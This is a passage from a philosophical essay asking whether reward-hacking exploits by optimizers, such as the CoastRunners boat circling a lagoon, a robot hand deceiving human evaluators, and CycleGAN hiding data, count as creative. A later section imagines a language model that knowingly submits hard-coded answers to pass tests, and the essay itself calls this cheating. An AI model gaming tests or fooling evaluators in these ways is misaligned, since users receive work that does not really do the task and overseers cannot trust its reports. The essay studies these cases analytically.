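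This is a convincing reason to say that the boat failed at its task, but a less convincing reason to say that the lagoon circuit had no value. A commissioned portrait that the sitter rejects as a poor likeness may still be a good painting. Brainard makes a similar point about a piece of street art by Banksy, which is at once graffiti, vandalism, painting and social criticism. Anyone who judges it as only one of these has to say why that one matters most. The lagoon circuit is likewise both a terrible race and an excellent way to score points. People also sometimes find a use for a failed product years later.

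It can also be unclear what the designers' standard is. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The researchers trained the system on the judgments of people who watched its attempts, rather than on a formula for success. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look to the evaluator as if it was grasping the object. If the designers' standard were whatever their evaluators approved, this would have been a success. To call it a failure, we have to appeal to what the evaluators would have said if they had seen the hand from another angle. That standard is sensible, but nobody applied it at the time. In CoastRunners there were two groups of designers, since the game's developers decided to award points for targets and the OpenAI researchers decided to train a program on those points.

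### Truth by stipulation

A critic could define value as achieving what the designers intended. Step 3 would then follow, but only because it would restate the first premise. The conclusion would hold for every exploit, and nobody would need to examine one to know it. The gripper that forced its fingers open would get the same verdict as the sorting program that returned an empty list, provided that both counted as exploits.

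The verdict could also change while the behaviour stayed the same. If one team trained CycleGAN to translate maps and another trained an identical system to conceal photographs, the hidden signal would have no value for the first team but would be what the second wanted. And if a developer testing a learning algorithm intends only a high score, a program that finds a loophole has achieved the intended outcome, so by definition it hasn't gamed the specification.

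Someone with the opposite view could argue the same way. If we define the value of a solution as its score, every high-scoring exploit is valuable, and the lagoon circuit is worth more than any completed race. That argument would be just as valid, but we would learn just as little about the boat from it.

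## The view that an exploit needs only to work, or needs no value at all

The lagoon circuit was useless as a race, but this counts against its creativity only if creativity requires that kind of value. Some philosophers require much less of a creative product, and others think it needs no value at all. They often use torture as an example. Livingston quotes the psychologist Carl Rogers, who wrote in 1954 that one person may discover a way to relieve pain while another devises a subtler torture for political prisoners, and that both seemed creative to him.

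### An effective means to an end

Livingston's own account starts from the high jump. In 1961 the Russian jumper Valeriy Brumel was the first to clear 2.23 metres, using the familiar straddle technique. Richard Fosbury won Olympic gold in 1968 by turning his back to the bar just before take-off, a method he had worked out himself. Debbie Brill, a Canadian, developed a similar jump about two years after Fosbury did, without having heard of his. All three wanted to clear the highest bar they could within the rules. Livingston thinks that Fosbury and Brill were creative and Brumel was not, because only they found a new means to that end.

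Livingston concludes that creativity is originality in devising an effective means to some end. More exactly, an action is creative if and only if the agent performs it successfully by some means, has never used that means for that kind of action before, and uses it intentionally without relying on knowledge that somebody else has done so. The end can be good, bad or indifferent. A sadist who builds a device that causes more pain than any before it has done something creative, because the device works. The agent need not approve of the end either, since people can find clever new ways to satisfy impulses they despise.

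Livingston does require that an invention succeed, and the inventor's belief that it will work isn't enough. The elaborate chess opening that loses to any decent player is not creative, because its inventor wanted to win. But Livingston also imagines a novice who wants to lose at chess and discovers, after some thought and experiment, that it helps to bring the king out early. Livingston counts this as mildly creative. The move would be a blunder for most players, but it is effective for the novice only because the novice wants to lose.

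The lagoon circuit works the same way. If a human player wanted nothing but points and found the circle independently, it would be a clear case of creativity by Livingston's definition. If another player drove the same circle in the hope of winning the race, it would be no more creative than the chess opening. The CoastRunners program does not fit either description. Its objective was the score, but an objective is a formula used to adjust behaviour, and it is a further claim that the program had a high score as its end. The researchers certainly had ends, but they wanted a well-run race, and they did not devise the circle. So before we can apply Livingston's test, we have to decide whose end counts. (The definition also requires intentional use, which raises the separate issue of whether only agents can create.)

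Livingston allows for partial success. Some early aircraft generated enough lift to leave the ground and then crashed because nobody could steer them. The attempt to get lift was creative because it worked, although the attempt to fly failed. It is hard to count the boat as a partial success, because circling in a lagoon, however well timed, is not part of finishing a race in the way that lift is part of flying. The robot arm that forced open its disabled gripper is a better candidate. Its movement was an effective way to do the task, which was to move the box, though not to move it without grasping it, as the researchers expected.

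### Good of its kind

The philosopher Berys Gaut thinks that effectiveness is the wrong test of creativity. In *The Value of Malevolent Creativity*, Pearson (2020) reports Gaut's counterexample of a terrorist plot that the police foil. The plot achieves nothing, but it may still have been creative, because the creativity lay in thinking it up. Livingston argues that creative failures always partly succeed, but Pearson notes that Livingston does not discuss a plot that fails completely.

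In *The value of creativity* (2018), Gaut argues instead that a creative thing must be good of its kind. The foiled plot can meet this requirement because it may be a good plan of its kind, whether or not anyone carries it out. Gaut's view draws on the philosopher Peter Geach's distinction between being good of a kind and simply being good. Brainard explains that a serial killer can be good at killing, although it is not good that anyone is a serial killer. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a new way of using blades and pulleys that is good as a method of torture without being good.

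Gaut can therefore keep a value condition and still accept that torturers are sometimes creative. In *Philosophising About Creativity* (Gaut and Kieran 2018), he concludes that creativity is only conditionally valuable. It is worth having when the kind of thing produced is worth having, as with medical devices but not torture. Gaut also requires creativity to involve an agent, but his value condition can be considered separately.

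Gaut's verdict on the boat depends on which kind we judge it by, racing or collecting points. Hills and Bird (2018) raise this problem in *Creativity Without Value* for any condition like Gaut's, since every object belongs to many kinds. They suggest that the relevant kind is usually the one the creator had in mind. That works for a torturer, but for an optimizer it reopens the dispute over whose intention matters.

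Brainard thinks that when something belongs to several kinds, we can still say how good it is as a member of each. It is harder to say whether its creativity is a good thing overall. Some electric shock devices, for example, are both medical devices and instruments of torture. This suggests that we could call the boat's circuit creative as point-collecting but not as racing, though "Was it creative?" would then have no single answer.

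If any kind counted instead, the condition would exclude no exploits, because every exploit is by definition good as a thing that scores well on its objective. The empty list that GenProg returned, for example, is a perfect example of output that passes GenProg's tests. A more reasonable rule would admit only kinds for which people already have standards. The lagoon circuit would still do well, because video game players compare scores. CycleGAN's hidden signal would be judged as steganography, the craft of concealing messages, where its invisibility would count in its favor and its fragility would count against it. The program that returned the empty list would be judged as a sorting program, and it would do badly because it doesn't sort its input.

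Sánchez-Dorado (2020), in *Novel & worthy*, has the opposite worry, that Gaut's kinds are too narrow. She thinks people who reluctantly call the September 11 attacks creative may be crediting the attackers with strategic or organizational skill, a broader merit than being good at terrorism. Similarly, someone who calls the boat ingenious may be thinking of how precisely it timed its circle rather than the points it scored.

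The claim that creative things are good of their kind is also different from the claim that creativity makes them good. Brainard reads Gaut as making the second claim, which implies that a creative screenplay is a better screenplay for being creative. But Grant, in *Creativity as an Artistic Merit*, observes that creativity helps make artworks good but does not help make many other creative things good of their kind. Exploits seem to belong with those other things, since a second boat that copied the lagoon circuit would score just as well as the first.

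### No value at all

Hills and Bird go further and drop the value condition. They imagine a torturer who designs a new variation on the rack, but it kills people before they have suffered much. The device isn't good, even as a method of torture, and it doesn't give its inventor what he wanted. Hills and Bird think he may still have exercised creativity in coming up with it.

This is a problem for Gaut if the relevant kind is torture, but less clearly one for Livingston. The device does kill, and some part of the new mechanism presumably worked, so Livingston could treat it like the aircraft that got off the ground. Hills and Bird's mathematical examples are harder to treat this way. In his *Grundgesetze*, Gottlob Frege tried to derive mathematics from logic, but the work turned out to contain a contradiction. It inspired Bertrand Russell, but Hills and Bird argue that Frege would have been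 just as creative if he had never published it. Girolamo Saccheri's failed attempts in 1733 to prove Euclid's parallel postulate had no useful influence, yet historians still recognize their creativity.

Hills and Bird also argue that we can recognize creativity before we assess value. The Britannia Bridge of 1850 carried trains through two rectangular wrought-iron tubes and had a far longer span than earlier wrought-iron bridges. They say we can see how imaginative this was without knowing whether the bridge was beautiful or whether the island of Anglesey benefited from a railway. That may be so, but they also tell us that the tubes made the bridge strong enough, so we already know that the design worked, which is the only value Livingston requires.

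Hills and Bird's other main argument concerns the astronomer William Herschel, who discovered Uranus and infrared radiation. Herschel also believed that the Moon resembled the English countryside and that the Sun had a cool, inhabited surface. Hills and Bird find it unrealistic to attribute his good and bad ideas to different dispositions. They think both came from the same powerful imagination, so they call both creative. Dharna and colleagues make much the same point about optimizers, saying that one search process produces both breakthroughs and loopholes.

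In place of value, Hills and Bird propose four linked dispositions. A creative person has many ideas, has new ideas, generates them with the imagination, and is motivated to carry them through. Creative products result from these dispositions. The imagination matters most here, and Hills and Bird describe it as searching a space of possibilities. They also require it to represent something, which excludes original nonsense with no content. According to Sánchez-Dorado, Hills and Bird's companion article, *Against creativity* (2018), gives imagination two uses: finding a way to meet several constraints at once, as a poet does in fitting an emotion to a verse form, and bringing together ideas from different traditions.

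If Hills and Bird are right, what matters is how the program arrived at circling the lagoon, not its high score or its failure to finish the race. The evidence on this is mixed. Optimizers are fertile, since they try out enormous numbers of candidates, and "searching a space of possibilities" is almost a definition of what they do. However, a program can search by trial and error without representing a possibility before it acts. The boat might have entered the lagoon by accident and then repeated whatever had earned points. AlphaGo evaluates positions that have not yet arisen on the board, so it has a better claim to something like imagination. This would be a reason, independent of which result people wanted, to rank Move 37 above the boat's circling.

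Searching through represented possibilities may not be enough either. Gaut and Kieran describe somebody who fills in a Sudoku square by imagining each number in turn and checking it, which uses imagination but doesn't seem creative. Hills and Bird are liberal about the forms imagination can take, which leaves room for unusual cases. But a program would also need something that counts as motivation.

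Hills and Bird argue that creativity tends to lead to good results only when people have valuable models to learn from and the judgment to tell which of their new ideas are good. Where these are missing, they think creativity without value is likely. This fits CoastRunners fairly well, since the program had no example races to learn from and only the score to guide it. AlphaGo Zero had no human examples either, but it was scored on winning, which was what people wanted from it.

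### Defending the value condition

Pearson thinks the Herschel argument has the order backwards. We call people creative because of the creative things they make. A musician has to write creative songs before we call them creative, and it does not follow that every later song is creative. The same reply applies to programs. Even if Move 37 was creative, an exploit is not creative just because a similar search produced it.

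Brainard raises a different objection to the same argument, using the example of Ted, a teenager who spends his free time passively watching TikTok videos. One day Ted has an idea for a joke, films it, and posts an original and funny video. Then he goes back to watching. Ted is not a creative person, but he has done one creative thing, so a creative product need not come from a lasting creative disposition. If that is right, the CoastRunners program could be credited with one creative circuit without being shown to be creative in general. But Brainard still requires a creative process, so the doubts about trial and error remain.

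Sánchez-Dorado defends the view that creativity requires value by looking at how people talk about creative crimes. Hills and Bird point out that creativity makes a murder worse, so "creative" can hardly be praise there. She replies that we are outraged because the criminal has put a real merit to a terrible use. She adds that we feel uneasy using the word and say we have to "admit" or "concede" that a crime was creative, which would be strange if the word were neutral. She also finds it hard to imagine people calling a totally ineffective crime creative.

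This is reasonable evidence that "creative" usually carries some credit, but it is less helpful with exploits. Lehman and colleagues call their misbehaving creatures creative without apparent reluctance, perhaps because no one was harmed. An exploit also has to score well to count as one, so every exploit works to some degree. Exploits therefore can't show whether people would refuse to call something creative if it did not work at all, which is where Livingston disagrees with Hills and Bird.

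Pearson defends the value condition differently, by locating the value in the experience of whoever calls the thing creative. On this account, an original product gives the observer a kind of surprise that is at least partly positive, similar to awe, wonder or curiosity. Pearson applies this even to the September 11 attacks, citing research that found curiosity was one of the main emotions that led Americans to follow the news coverage. That evidence is weak, because people can be curious about a disaster without valuing anything about it.

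The idea is more convincing for exploits. Researchers in digital evolution traded stories about them for years and presumably enjoyed doing so. They could enjoy a falling creature's somersault and still throw the result away. But this kind of value is little more than pleasant surprise, and it fades with experience as other surprise does. Boden already lists surprise as a separate requirement.

### Which verdicts require a further choice

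A critic cannot dismiss an exploit on any of the three accounts merely because the designers rejected it. For Livingston, their rejection matters only if the relevant end is the designers' own. If the relevant end is a high score, every exploit is effective, and an exploit can fail to be creative only because it was not original or nobody used it intentionally. If the relevant end is the designers', the lagoon circuit fails, but a gait that gets a robot across the room on its elbows may partly succeed.

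Gaut's condition leaves more room for choice, because one exploit can belong to many kinds, whether or not anyone wanted it to. Anyone who applies the condition has to defend the kind they pick.

For Hills and Bird, by contrast, creativity does not require value, so the choice of end or kind makes no difference. The open question is how much a process must have in common with human imagination and motivation. The boat may qualify if trial and error is enough. But if a creator has to represent possibilities before trying them, one program could be creative and another not, even if both drove the same circle for the same score.

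## The view that creativity requires an agent, and the case against it

Gaut and Livingston disagree about what kind of value creativity needs, but both think that only agents can create. On their view, whether the lagoon circuit in CoastRunners was creative depends partly on whether anyone meant to drive it, so resolving every dispute about the score would not be enough to decide.

### Snowflakes, pearls and sunsets

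The agency condition is the claim that only what an agent produces can be creative. Its defenders point to natural things that seem to meet every other requirement for creativity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an intricate snowflake, a striking sunset and a new pattern of dunes in a desert, all new and beautiful but not creative. *Creativity Without Agency* (Currie and Turner, 2023) quotes Gaut's examples, which include an oyster's pearl and a tree's elegant canopy. Gaut thinks these are not creative because creativity is something we praise, and "we do not praise anything other than agents and their products".

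Some philosophers add that the agent must act intentionally. A snowboarder may leave tracks that form a pleasing pattern when seen from high above, but if the snowboarder had no idea of this, the pattern seems no more creative than sand dunes.

In *Attributing Creativity*, Paul and Stokes develop these intuitions into a theory of what "creative" means. They think a creative product must be new and valuable and come about in the right kind of way. They consider several accounts of the right way, such as not copying and not following a fixed procedure, and favour one based on agency. A thin version of their condition requires only that the product be the non-accidental result of somebody's agency. A richer version uses Gaut's notion of flair. Creating with flair requires acting with a purpose, understanding the domain rather than applying information by rote, judging when a rule or constraint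 is appropriate, and evaluating the work along the way to know when to continue, change course or stop.

Paul and Stokes argue partly from how people defend calling something creative. If Maggie calls Jackson Pollock's painting *White Light* creative and Phil asks why, she will probably explain how Pollock dripped and threw paint onto a canvas on the floor, and how he wanted the work to express the artist's own gestures. Paul and Stokes conclude that people who call a product creative are at least implicitly making a claim about the process behind it. They also think that anyone who says "*Guernica* is creative, but no one is responsible for it" has misunderstood the word. Finally, they imagine a world whose inhabitants make things like our artworks and tools entirely by instinct, as easily as we breathe, and they think this world would contain no creativity.

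Paul and Stokes admit that none of these arguments is conclusive alone, and exploits make the first one look weaker. Lehman and colleagues explain what is clever about Karl Sims's falling creatures by describing the physics of the fall. That explanation is about the solution, and they could have given it even if Sims had designed the creatures by hand. The imaginary world is also unlikely to persuade anyone who already thinks evolution is creative, since evolution produces things without intention too.

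The best reason for the agency condition is probably that creativity is linked with praise. We don't normally praise people for things they aren't responsible for, so if "creative" is a term of praise, it seems to require a responsible agent. But artists often get credit for ideas that came to them unbidden. *Creativity, Spontaneity, and Merit* points out that standard theories of praise have trouble explaining this, because philosophers developed them for voluntary moral action and they emphasize effort and control. It argues that a poem can still be to the poet's credit, partly because of what is beautiful in how the poet thinks and feels. This makes control less important, but it doesn't obviously support calling a boat-racing program creative, because the program would need a way of thinking and feeling for us to admire.

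### Who gets the credit for an exploit?

If the agency condition is correct, the falling creatures were not creative. Evolution had no purpose, and Sims wanted creatures that walked.

Perhaps the designers are the relevant agents. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's proposed computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". The Stanford Encyclopedia connects this with the thought that any praise or blame for a program's output belongs to its makers. Defenders of the agency condition could then distinguish discoveries from exploits by what the designers wanted. AlphaGo's makers wanted strong moves and got one in Move 37, whereas the CoastRunners researchers wanted a well-run race, so for them the lagoon circuit was an accident, like the snowboarder's tracks.

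However, this works only for the thin version of the condition. Someone who commissions a symphony wants good music and may get it, but we don't call that person the composer. AlphaGo's makers did not choose Move 37, weigh it against the alternatives or decide when to stop looking. They created the program with flair, but not the move. If the program is not an agent, nobody created the move with flair, and the richer version excludes the move along with every exploit. For anyone who thinks Move 37 was creative, this is a strong objection to the richer version.

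The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey considers AlphaGo and evolved robots, including Sims's creatures, and finds it plausible that such systems produce new and valuable things by surprising, original and spontaneous processes. Agency is the one proposed requirement they still seem to lack, so whether they count as creative depends largely on whether creativity requires agency. Only a handful of philosophers explicitly endorse that requirement, and the psychologists whose definitions the encyclopedia cites don't mention it.

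### Creativity without praise

Currie and Turner reject the agency condition because they think evolution is creative. Their main example is the ceratopsids, horned dinosaurs including *Triceratops*, whose skulls evolved a wide variety of horns and frills. They agree that evolution has no intentions and deserves no praise, but they think we would lose very little if we stopped requiring praiseworthiness for creativity.

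Biologists have long called natural selection creative, but this gives only limited support to the case against requiring an agent. Stephen Jay Gould thought that selection's creativity was the essence of Darwinism. Beatty (2013), in *The Creativity of Natural Selection*, replies that Darwinians have differed greatly on whether selection is creative. In the mid-twentieth century they stressed selection's importance relative to chance mutation, and by the 1970s and early 1980s they stressed its importance relative to chance more generally. These are claims about what causes evolutionary change, and someone could accept them without holding any view about creativity in Boden's sense.

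Currie and Turner argue more directly by finding a biological counterpart for each of Boden's three kinds of creativity. Combination corresponds to sexual reproduction, which combines the genes of two parents, as when a horse and a donkey produce a mule. Exploration corresponds to a population's movement across an evolutionary landscape, where each location stands for a possible organism and its height for that organism's fitness. Transformation corresponds to changes that open up new possibilities, such as the evolution of bodies with many cells, which could grow much larger than a single cell and divide work among their cells. Such changes are rare, but Currie and Turner reply that people rarely transform a conceptual space either, unless we use a low standard for what counts as transformation.

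Currie and Turner then use one of Gaut's own distinctions against him. Gaut calls imagination a vehicle for creativity rather than a source of it, because people often use it to create but it isn't essential. Currie and Turner say the same about purpose and understanding. In their view, a process has flair if it combines, explores or transforms, is sensitive to its context, is spontaneous, and leads people to ask how it produced its results. People meet these conditions by pursuing goals and understanding what they are doing, whereas evolution meets them through mutation, birth and death. Evolution also differs from spilled paint because, although mutations may be random, selection favours the ones that suit the environment, and nothing similar happens to a spill.

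Currie and Turner mention sophisticated artificial intelligence as an obvious candidate for this kind of flair but discuss no particular programs. Many evolved exploits seem to qualify. For example, Charles Ofria's organisms were very sensitive to context. When Ofria randomized the inputs in the test environment, the population evolved a different way to pass the test. Hardly anybody would have predicted this, and it led the researchers to ask how it had happened.

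The conditions may be too easy to meet, though. A river's course is sensitive to the terrain, hard to predict in detail and interesting to geologists, so it might count as creative. Currie and Turner could accept this, since they are willing to call the geological processes that produce gemstones creative. But then calling an exploit creative is a weaker claim than Lehman and colleagues seem to have intended when they compared evolution with a human inventor.

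Paul and Stokes call a product creative because of the process that made it, but Currie and Turner's second proposal reverses this order. They call a process creative because its products are worth engaging with aesthetically and learning about the process deepens that engagement. They understand "aesthetically" broadly enough to include appreciating how well Velcro works. Gaut imagines somebody who thrashes about in a dark room full of paint and happens to produce a brilliant abstract painting. Currie and Turner accept that this process was creative, but say the person deserves no praise for it.

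This "product-first" account fits the exploit collections well. The empty list that GenProg returned is dull until one learns why it passed the tests. However, Currie and Turner say that a fossil skull is an aesthetic thing because of its role in human practices of collecting, studying and displaying. Two identical exploits might then differ in creativity if one researcher published the story and another fixed the bug and forgot it. Currie and Turner could reply that the forgotten exploit was still worth engaging with, but they would then need a standard of worth that doesn't depend on what people actually collect.

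They would also accept two concepts of creativity, one that involves goals and understanding and one that doesn't. They prefer a single concept but admit that the choice is partly a matter of taste. If we accept two, only the first requires an agent. The boat could then be creative only in the second sense, which doesn't involve praise.

### Blind variation in human thought

Another reply to the agency condition is that human creativity is more like evolution than it seems. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention. People generate ideas without knowing which will be useful, then keep the good ones. Currie and Turner trace this idea through Karl Popper to Daniel Dennett, and illustrate it with a songwriter who writes hundreds of haphazard lyrics and later picks a few for a song. If Campbell is right, Novitz cannot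 dismiss Charles Goodyear's rubber, or an evolved exploit, merely because it came from trial and error.

Campbell argued that people must go past the limits of their foresight to make a real gain, because an idea they already know will work doesn't take them beyond what they know. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who later expressed the theory mathematically, stresses that this blindness comes in degrees. Using the quadratic formula is hardly blind at all, because one knows in advance that it will give the right answer, while letting one's mind wander is much blinder.

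Kronfeldner (2017), in *Explaining creativity*, agrees that creativity excludes perfect foresight but thinks that "blind" covers too many things. It can mean:

- random, so that every variation is equally likely
- undirected, so that the conditions a variation has to suit do not make it any more likely to occur
- error-prone, so that nothing guarantees that a variation will be any good

Kronfeldner's example of the second sense is a giraffe's neck. Biologists think that tall trees favour long-necked giraffes once such giraffes exist, but don't make mutations for longer necks more likely. Human ideas are different, because what people know about a problem affects which ideas they have as well as which they keep. Campbell's theory is therefore wrong about people if "blind" means undirected. If it means error-prone, the theory is true but doesn't explain how anybody gets a good idea. Simonton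 once suggested that an unconscious process shuffles ideas by chance, but Kronfeldner objects that this is hard to test because the process is so well hidden.

Kronfeldner's own account requires originality and spontaneity. Originality is partial independence from an existing example, which excludes copying. Spontaneity is partial independence from what one already knows, which excludes routine. A potter who invents a technique and uses it to make another pot is still following a routine, even if nobody else has ever used the technique. Spontaneity is compatible with having a goal. Kekulé was trying to find the structure of benzene when, according to his disputed story, he dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail, but he could not foresee the answer or control when it came.

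Neither condition requires freedom from causes. Kekulé's dream may have had ordinary causes, such as a visit to a zoo, and it would still have been creative because those causes had nothing to do with benzene. If Kronfeldner is right, we can't deny that AlphaGo is creative just because its moves follow from rules. It is more useful to ask how a program's search depends on examples and on what it has already learned.

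### How blind are optimizers?

Evolutionary algorithms come closest to the biological case. In a typical one, mutation randomly changes a candidate's description without using the objective, so a change that makes a creature fall faster is no more likely to occur when falling scores well. If it does score well, selection makes copies of that creature more common. Later mutations then start from higher-scoring candidates, but each mutation is still undirected.

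Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, is very different. Suppose *w* stands for all the network's adjustable numbers and *L*(*w*) for the penalty that training should reduce. Each step replaces *w* with

*w* − η∇*L*(*w*),

where ∇*L*(*w*) is the slope, which points in the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, and η is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. The penalty changes by about −η‖∇*L*(*w*)‖², so a small enough step reduces it unless the ground is flat. In practice, programs estimate the slope from a sample of the data, so some steps make the penalty larger. Even so, the objective itself determines the direction of the change, which makes gradient descent about as directed as a process can be.

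But the slope describes only the effect of small changes to the network. CycleGAN's code for hiding photographs in maps was the cumulative result of training steps that each made the reconstructions a little better, and nothing in the first step specified it. So whether we call gradient descent blind depends on whether we mean the small changes or the finished solution. Campbell's account fits gradient descent badly in any case, because gradient descent keeps adjusting one network rather than generating a range of candidates and keeping the best.

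A reinforcement learning program starts with no rewards to learn from, so its first actions are more or less haphazard, but what it tries next depends increasingly on what worked before. If the CoastRunners boat first came upon the lagoon's targets by accident, that discovery was fairly blind. After much training, its laps were guided by what had worked before, more like the potter's later pots. By Kronfeldner's standard, then, the original discovery has a better claim to be creative than the polished circuit in the video OpenAI published.

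These three methods easily meet the originality condition when they learn from a score alone, because they have no example to copy. They also meet the spontaneity condition, but perhaps for the wrong reason. Kronfeldner is describing people who know a good deal and go beyond it. An evolutionary algorithm has no knowledge in the ordinary sense for a mutation to go beyond, and if a lack of knowledge were enough for spontaneity, a dice roll would be spontaneous too.

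A program that only mutates, follows a slope or repeats rewarded actions has at most a weak version of Gaut's flair. The objective directs the search, and scoring is a kind of evaluation, but neither requires the program to understand its task or judge whether a constraint is appropriate.

### AlphaGo's simulated games

AlphaGo is less blind because it can examine a move before playing it. Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, asks whether this amounts to insight by the standards psychologists use for animals. In one of their experiments, a raven sees food hanging from its perch on a long string. It has to pull up some string, hold the slack with its foot, and repeat until it can reach the food. One raven pecked at the string a few times and then carried out the whole sequence without error. Researchers who call this insight mean that the bird first worked through the actions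 in its head.

Halina thinks AlphaGo does something similar to mental scenario building, since it can reject a bad move without ever having played it. Before each move, AlphaGo builds a tree of possible continuations. It follows a promising branch, adds a new move, and estimates who would win from there, partly by playing out the rest of the game quickly. It then uses the result to update its estimates for the earlier moves on that branch, and repeats the process. The search favours moves that AlphaGo learned to rate highly in training, but also gives some weight to moves it has seldom tried, which lets it go beyond its training. AlphaGo then plays the move it has examined most often.

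Insightful animals also seem to apply general knowledge, for example about weight or rigidity, to unfamiliar problems. AlphaGo lacks such knowledge. Human players can easily adjust to a variant like Tibetan Go, which gives extra points to a player who occupies all four corners of the board, but AlphaGo cannot, because everything it has learned concerns the standard game. Halina thinks that AlphaGo changed how people understand Go, though by a process unlike the one found in animals, and she doesn't conclude that it is uncreative.

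Her comparison supports ranking AlphaGo above the boat, but it doesn't separate discoveries from exploits. AlphaGo's simulated games follow the real rules and correctly identify the winner. With a faulty score or a buggy simulator, the same search could find a loophole by simulating the consequences of its moves, and it would have as much insight as before. The programs Halina describes still could not evaluate whether the score was the right one.

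### Reasoning about a loophole

Some language models write out their reasoning before they act, which makes a more deliberate kind of exploit possible. Suppose a user asks such a model to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests. The model writes that the tests use only five inputs, that code returning the five expected answers would pass, and that the user probably wants code that works for other inputs too. It still submits code that only returns the five answers.

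This exploit is hardly blind in any of Kronfeldner's senses. Information about the tests led the model to the idea, and the model had good reason to expect it to work before trying it. Unlike the boat, the model also had a description of what the user wanted. If we take the model's words at face value, it showed all four parts of flair: it had a purpose, understood the task well enough to find the gap in it, judged that it could ignore an unstated constraint, and compared two solutions before choosing one.

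The model's written reasoning is evidence of a plan only if it helped to produce the action, and a model could write a plausible explanation that had little effect on what it did. Even if the reasoning did guide the action, a defender of the agency condition can deny that the model understood the words or cared about the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports both as standard doubts about whether computers really think.

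Helliwell argues in *Can AI create with flair* that artificial systems can have flair if we require skill instead of understanding. That would strengthen the case for the language model, whose skill we can test by giving it different programs and seeing whether it still finds the gaps. It might also strengthen the case for AlphaGo, though only within Go. Helliwell recognizes that skill may require understanding and that flair may require agency. The second difficulty seems more serious, since Gaut introduced flair to describe how agents create. A skill-based definition of flair may identify an interesting group of processes without showing that anyone deserves praise for them.

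The language model may also do worse than the boat on originality. Language models learn from human writing, which includes discussions of how programmers cheat on tests. The model may have copied its trick from that writing, or followed a routine that earlier training had rewarded many times. To find out, we would have to know what was in the training data and how the model used it, and the model's written reasoning wouldn't necessarily show this.

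If the model thought of the trick itself and was responsible for using it, defenders of the agency condition would have no reason to deny it credit, but they would also have to accept that it might deserve blame. A responsible agent that knew what the user wanted and submitted the five answers anyway would have cheated, however inventive the trick was, whereas nobody could reasonably accuse Sims's creatures of cheating.

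## The space the designer intended and the space the program allows

Karl Sims meant his simulated creatures to cross the ground on limbs, but the ones that fell instead obeyed every rule in the simulator. People who argue about whether such cases are cheating often have different sets of solutions in mind. The intended space is the set of solutions that the designers would accept as attempts at the task. The implemented space is the set that the program and its environment allow. Many exploits lie in the implemented space but outside the intended one, though some lie in both.

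### Wiggins's four parts

Boden described a conceptual space by its rules, but Wiggins thinks she combined rules that determine what belongs to a space with rules that describe how a particular person explores it. An expert organist and a beginning student may both work in the style of Bach, but they use different techniques, so the expert can harmonize a chorale melody at first sight while the student struggles to do it at all.

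Wiggins therefore divides a creative search into four parts:

- *U*, the universe, which contains every possible concept, including unfinished ones and an empty one to start from
- *R*, the rules that pick out which members of *U* belong to the conceptual space *C*
- *T*, the rules for traversing the space, which amount to one creator's search method
- *E*, the rules for evaluating whatever the search finds

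*R* and *E* are separate because a bad limerick is still a limerick. Wiggins also wants *E* to apply outside *C*, so that something can score well without belonging to the accepted space. A reward function does this, since it returns a number for every situation the program can get into, including ones its designers never considered.

Nothing guarantees that *T* will stay inside *C*. If the search reaches concepts outside it, Wiggins calls this aberration. Let *B* be the set of these outside concepts:

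*B* = (everything *T* can reach) − *C*

The aberration is perfect if all of *B* is valuable according to *E*, productive if only some of it is, and pointless if none is. Wiggins deliberately chose the rather negative word "aberration" because new artistic styles often meet with hostility.

After perfect aberration, Wiggins would revise *R* so that *C* includes all the new concepts. After productive aberration, he would expand *R* to include the valuable ones and change *T* so that it stops producing the rest. After pointless aberration, he would change only *T*. However, he warns that training a program's search simply to match *R* may restrict what it can create.

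### An example with eight concepts

Suppose that *U* contains eight concepts, *a* to *h*. The designers' rules allow *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e*, so these five make up *C*. The search reaches *a*, *b*, *f*, *g* and *h* but misses *c*, *d* and *e*. The rules don't allow *f*, *g* or *h*, so *B* = {*f*, *g*, *h*}.

If the objective gives high scores to *f* and *g* but not to *h*, the search is productive aberration. If the designers look at the results and want none of the three, the same search is pointless aberration by their evaluation. If we instead take *R* to be whatever the program allows, which is all eight concepts, then *B* is empty and the search is not aberrant.

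| Rules that define *C* | Evaluation | *B* | Valued members of *B* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' rules | Objective | *f*, *g*, *h* | *f*, *g* | Productive aberration |
| Designers' rules | Designers | *f*, *g*, *h* | none | Pointless aberration |
| Whatever the program allows | Either | none | none | No aberration |

The search did the same thing each time. People who judge results by the objective should expand the space to include *f* and *g*, while the designers should change the search. Someone who holds the third view doesn't need to change anything.

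Designers of optimizers usually change the objective that guides the search, as Sims did, or block part of the space the program allows. They seldom rewrite the search method.

The framework allows both evaluations. Wiggins says that acceptability depends on the audience and that creators in the same field may evaluate things differently, which is how tonal harmony survived the arrival of modernism in music. But this doesn't tell us which audience to side with, so it doesn't settle the dispute about value.

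Wiggins says that *R* should define a set external to the creator, and supposes that a community has agreed on it. The limits of a program are external to the search, but nobody agreed on them, and often nobody knows what they are. The third reading also makes aberration impossible by definition, because a search can't produce anything the program doesn't allow. These are good reasons to prefer the designers' rules.

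The designers' rules also have a weakness, because much of *R* is unwritten. Krakovna and colleagues observe that false assumptions about a task are often "details that simply never occurred to the designer". If nobody thought about *f*, it is unclear whether *R* excluded it. We could show *f* to the designers and ask whether they would accept it as an attempt, but they might disagree with one another, or like *f* enough to conclude that they had always allowed it. Wiggins's formal rules can represent a borderline case because they score each concept from 0 to 1, with a cut-off of 0.5, but someone still has to choose the score.

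Wiggins also uses the term conceptual uninspiration for a space that contains nothing valuable according to *E*. CoastRunners comes close to this case, because no boat could match the lagoon circuit's score by completing the course normally. If only a score that high counts as valuable, the space of normal races contains nothing valuable, and a search can succeed only by leaving that space.

### Exploits in a Markov decision process

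Wiggins's concepts can be anything from chords to chemical structures, so it isn't obvious what they correspond to in a reinforcement learner. Lahikainen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024) propose several answers in *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes*. They were concerned that people call programs such as AlphaGo creative based on intuition, without checking them against any theory of creativity.

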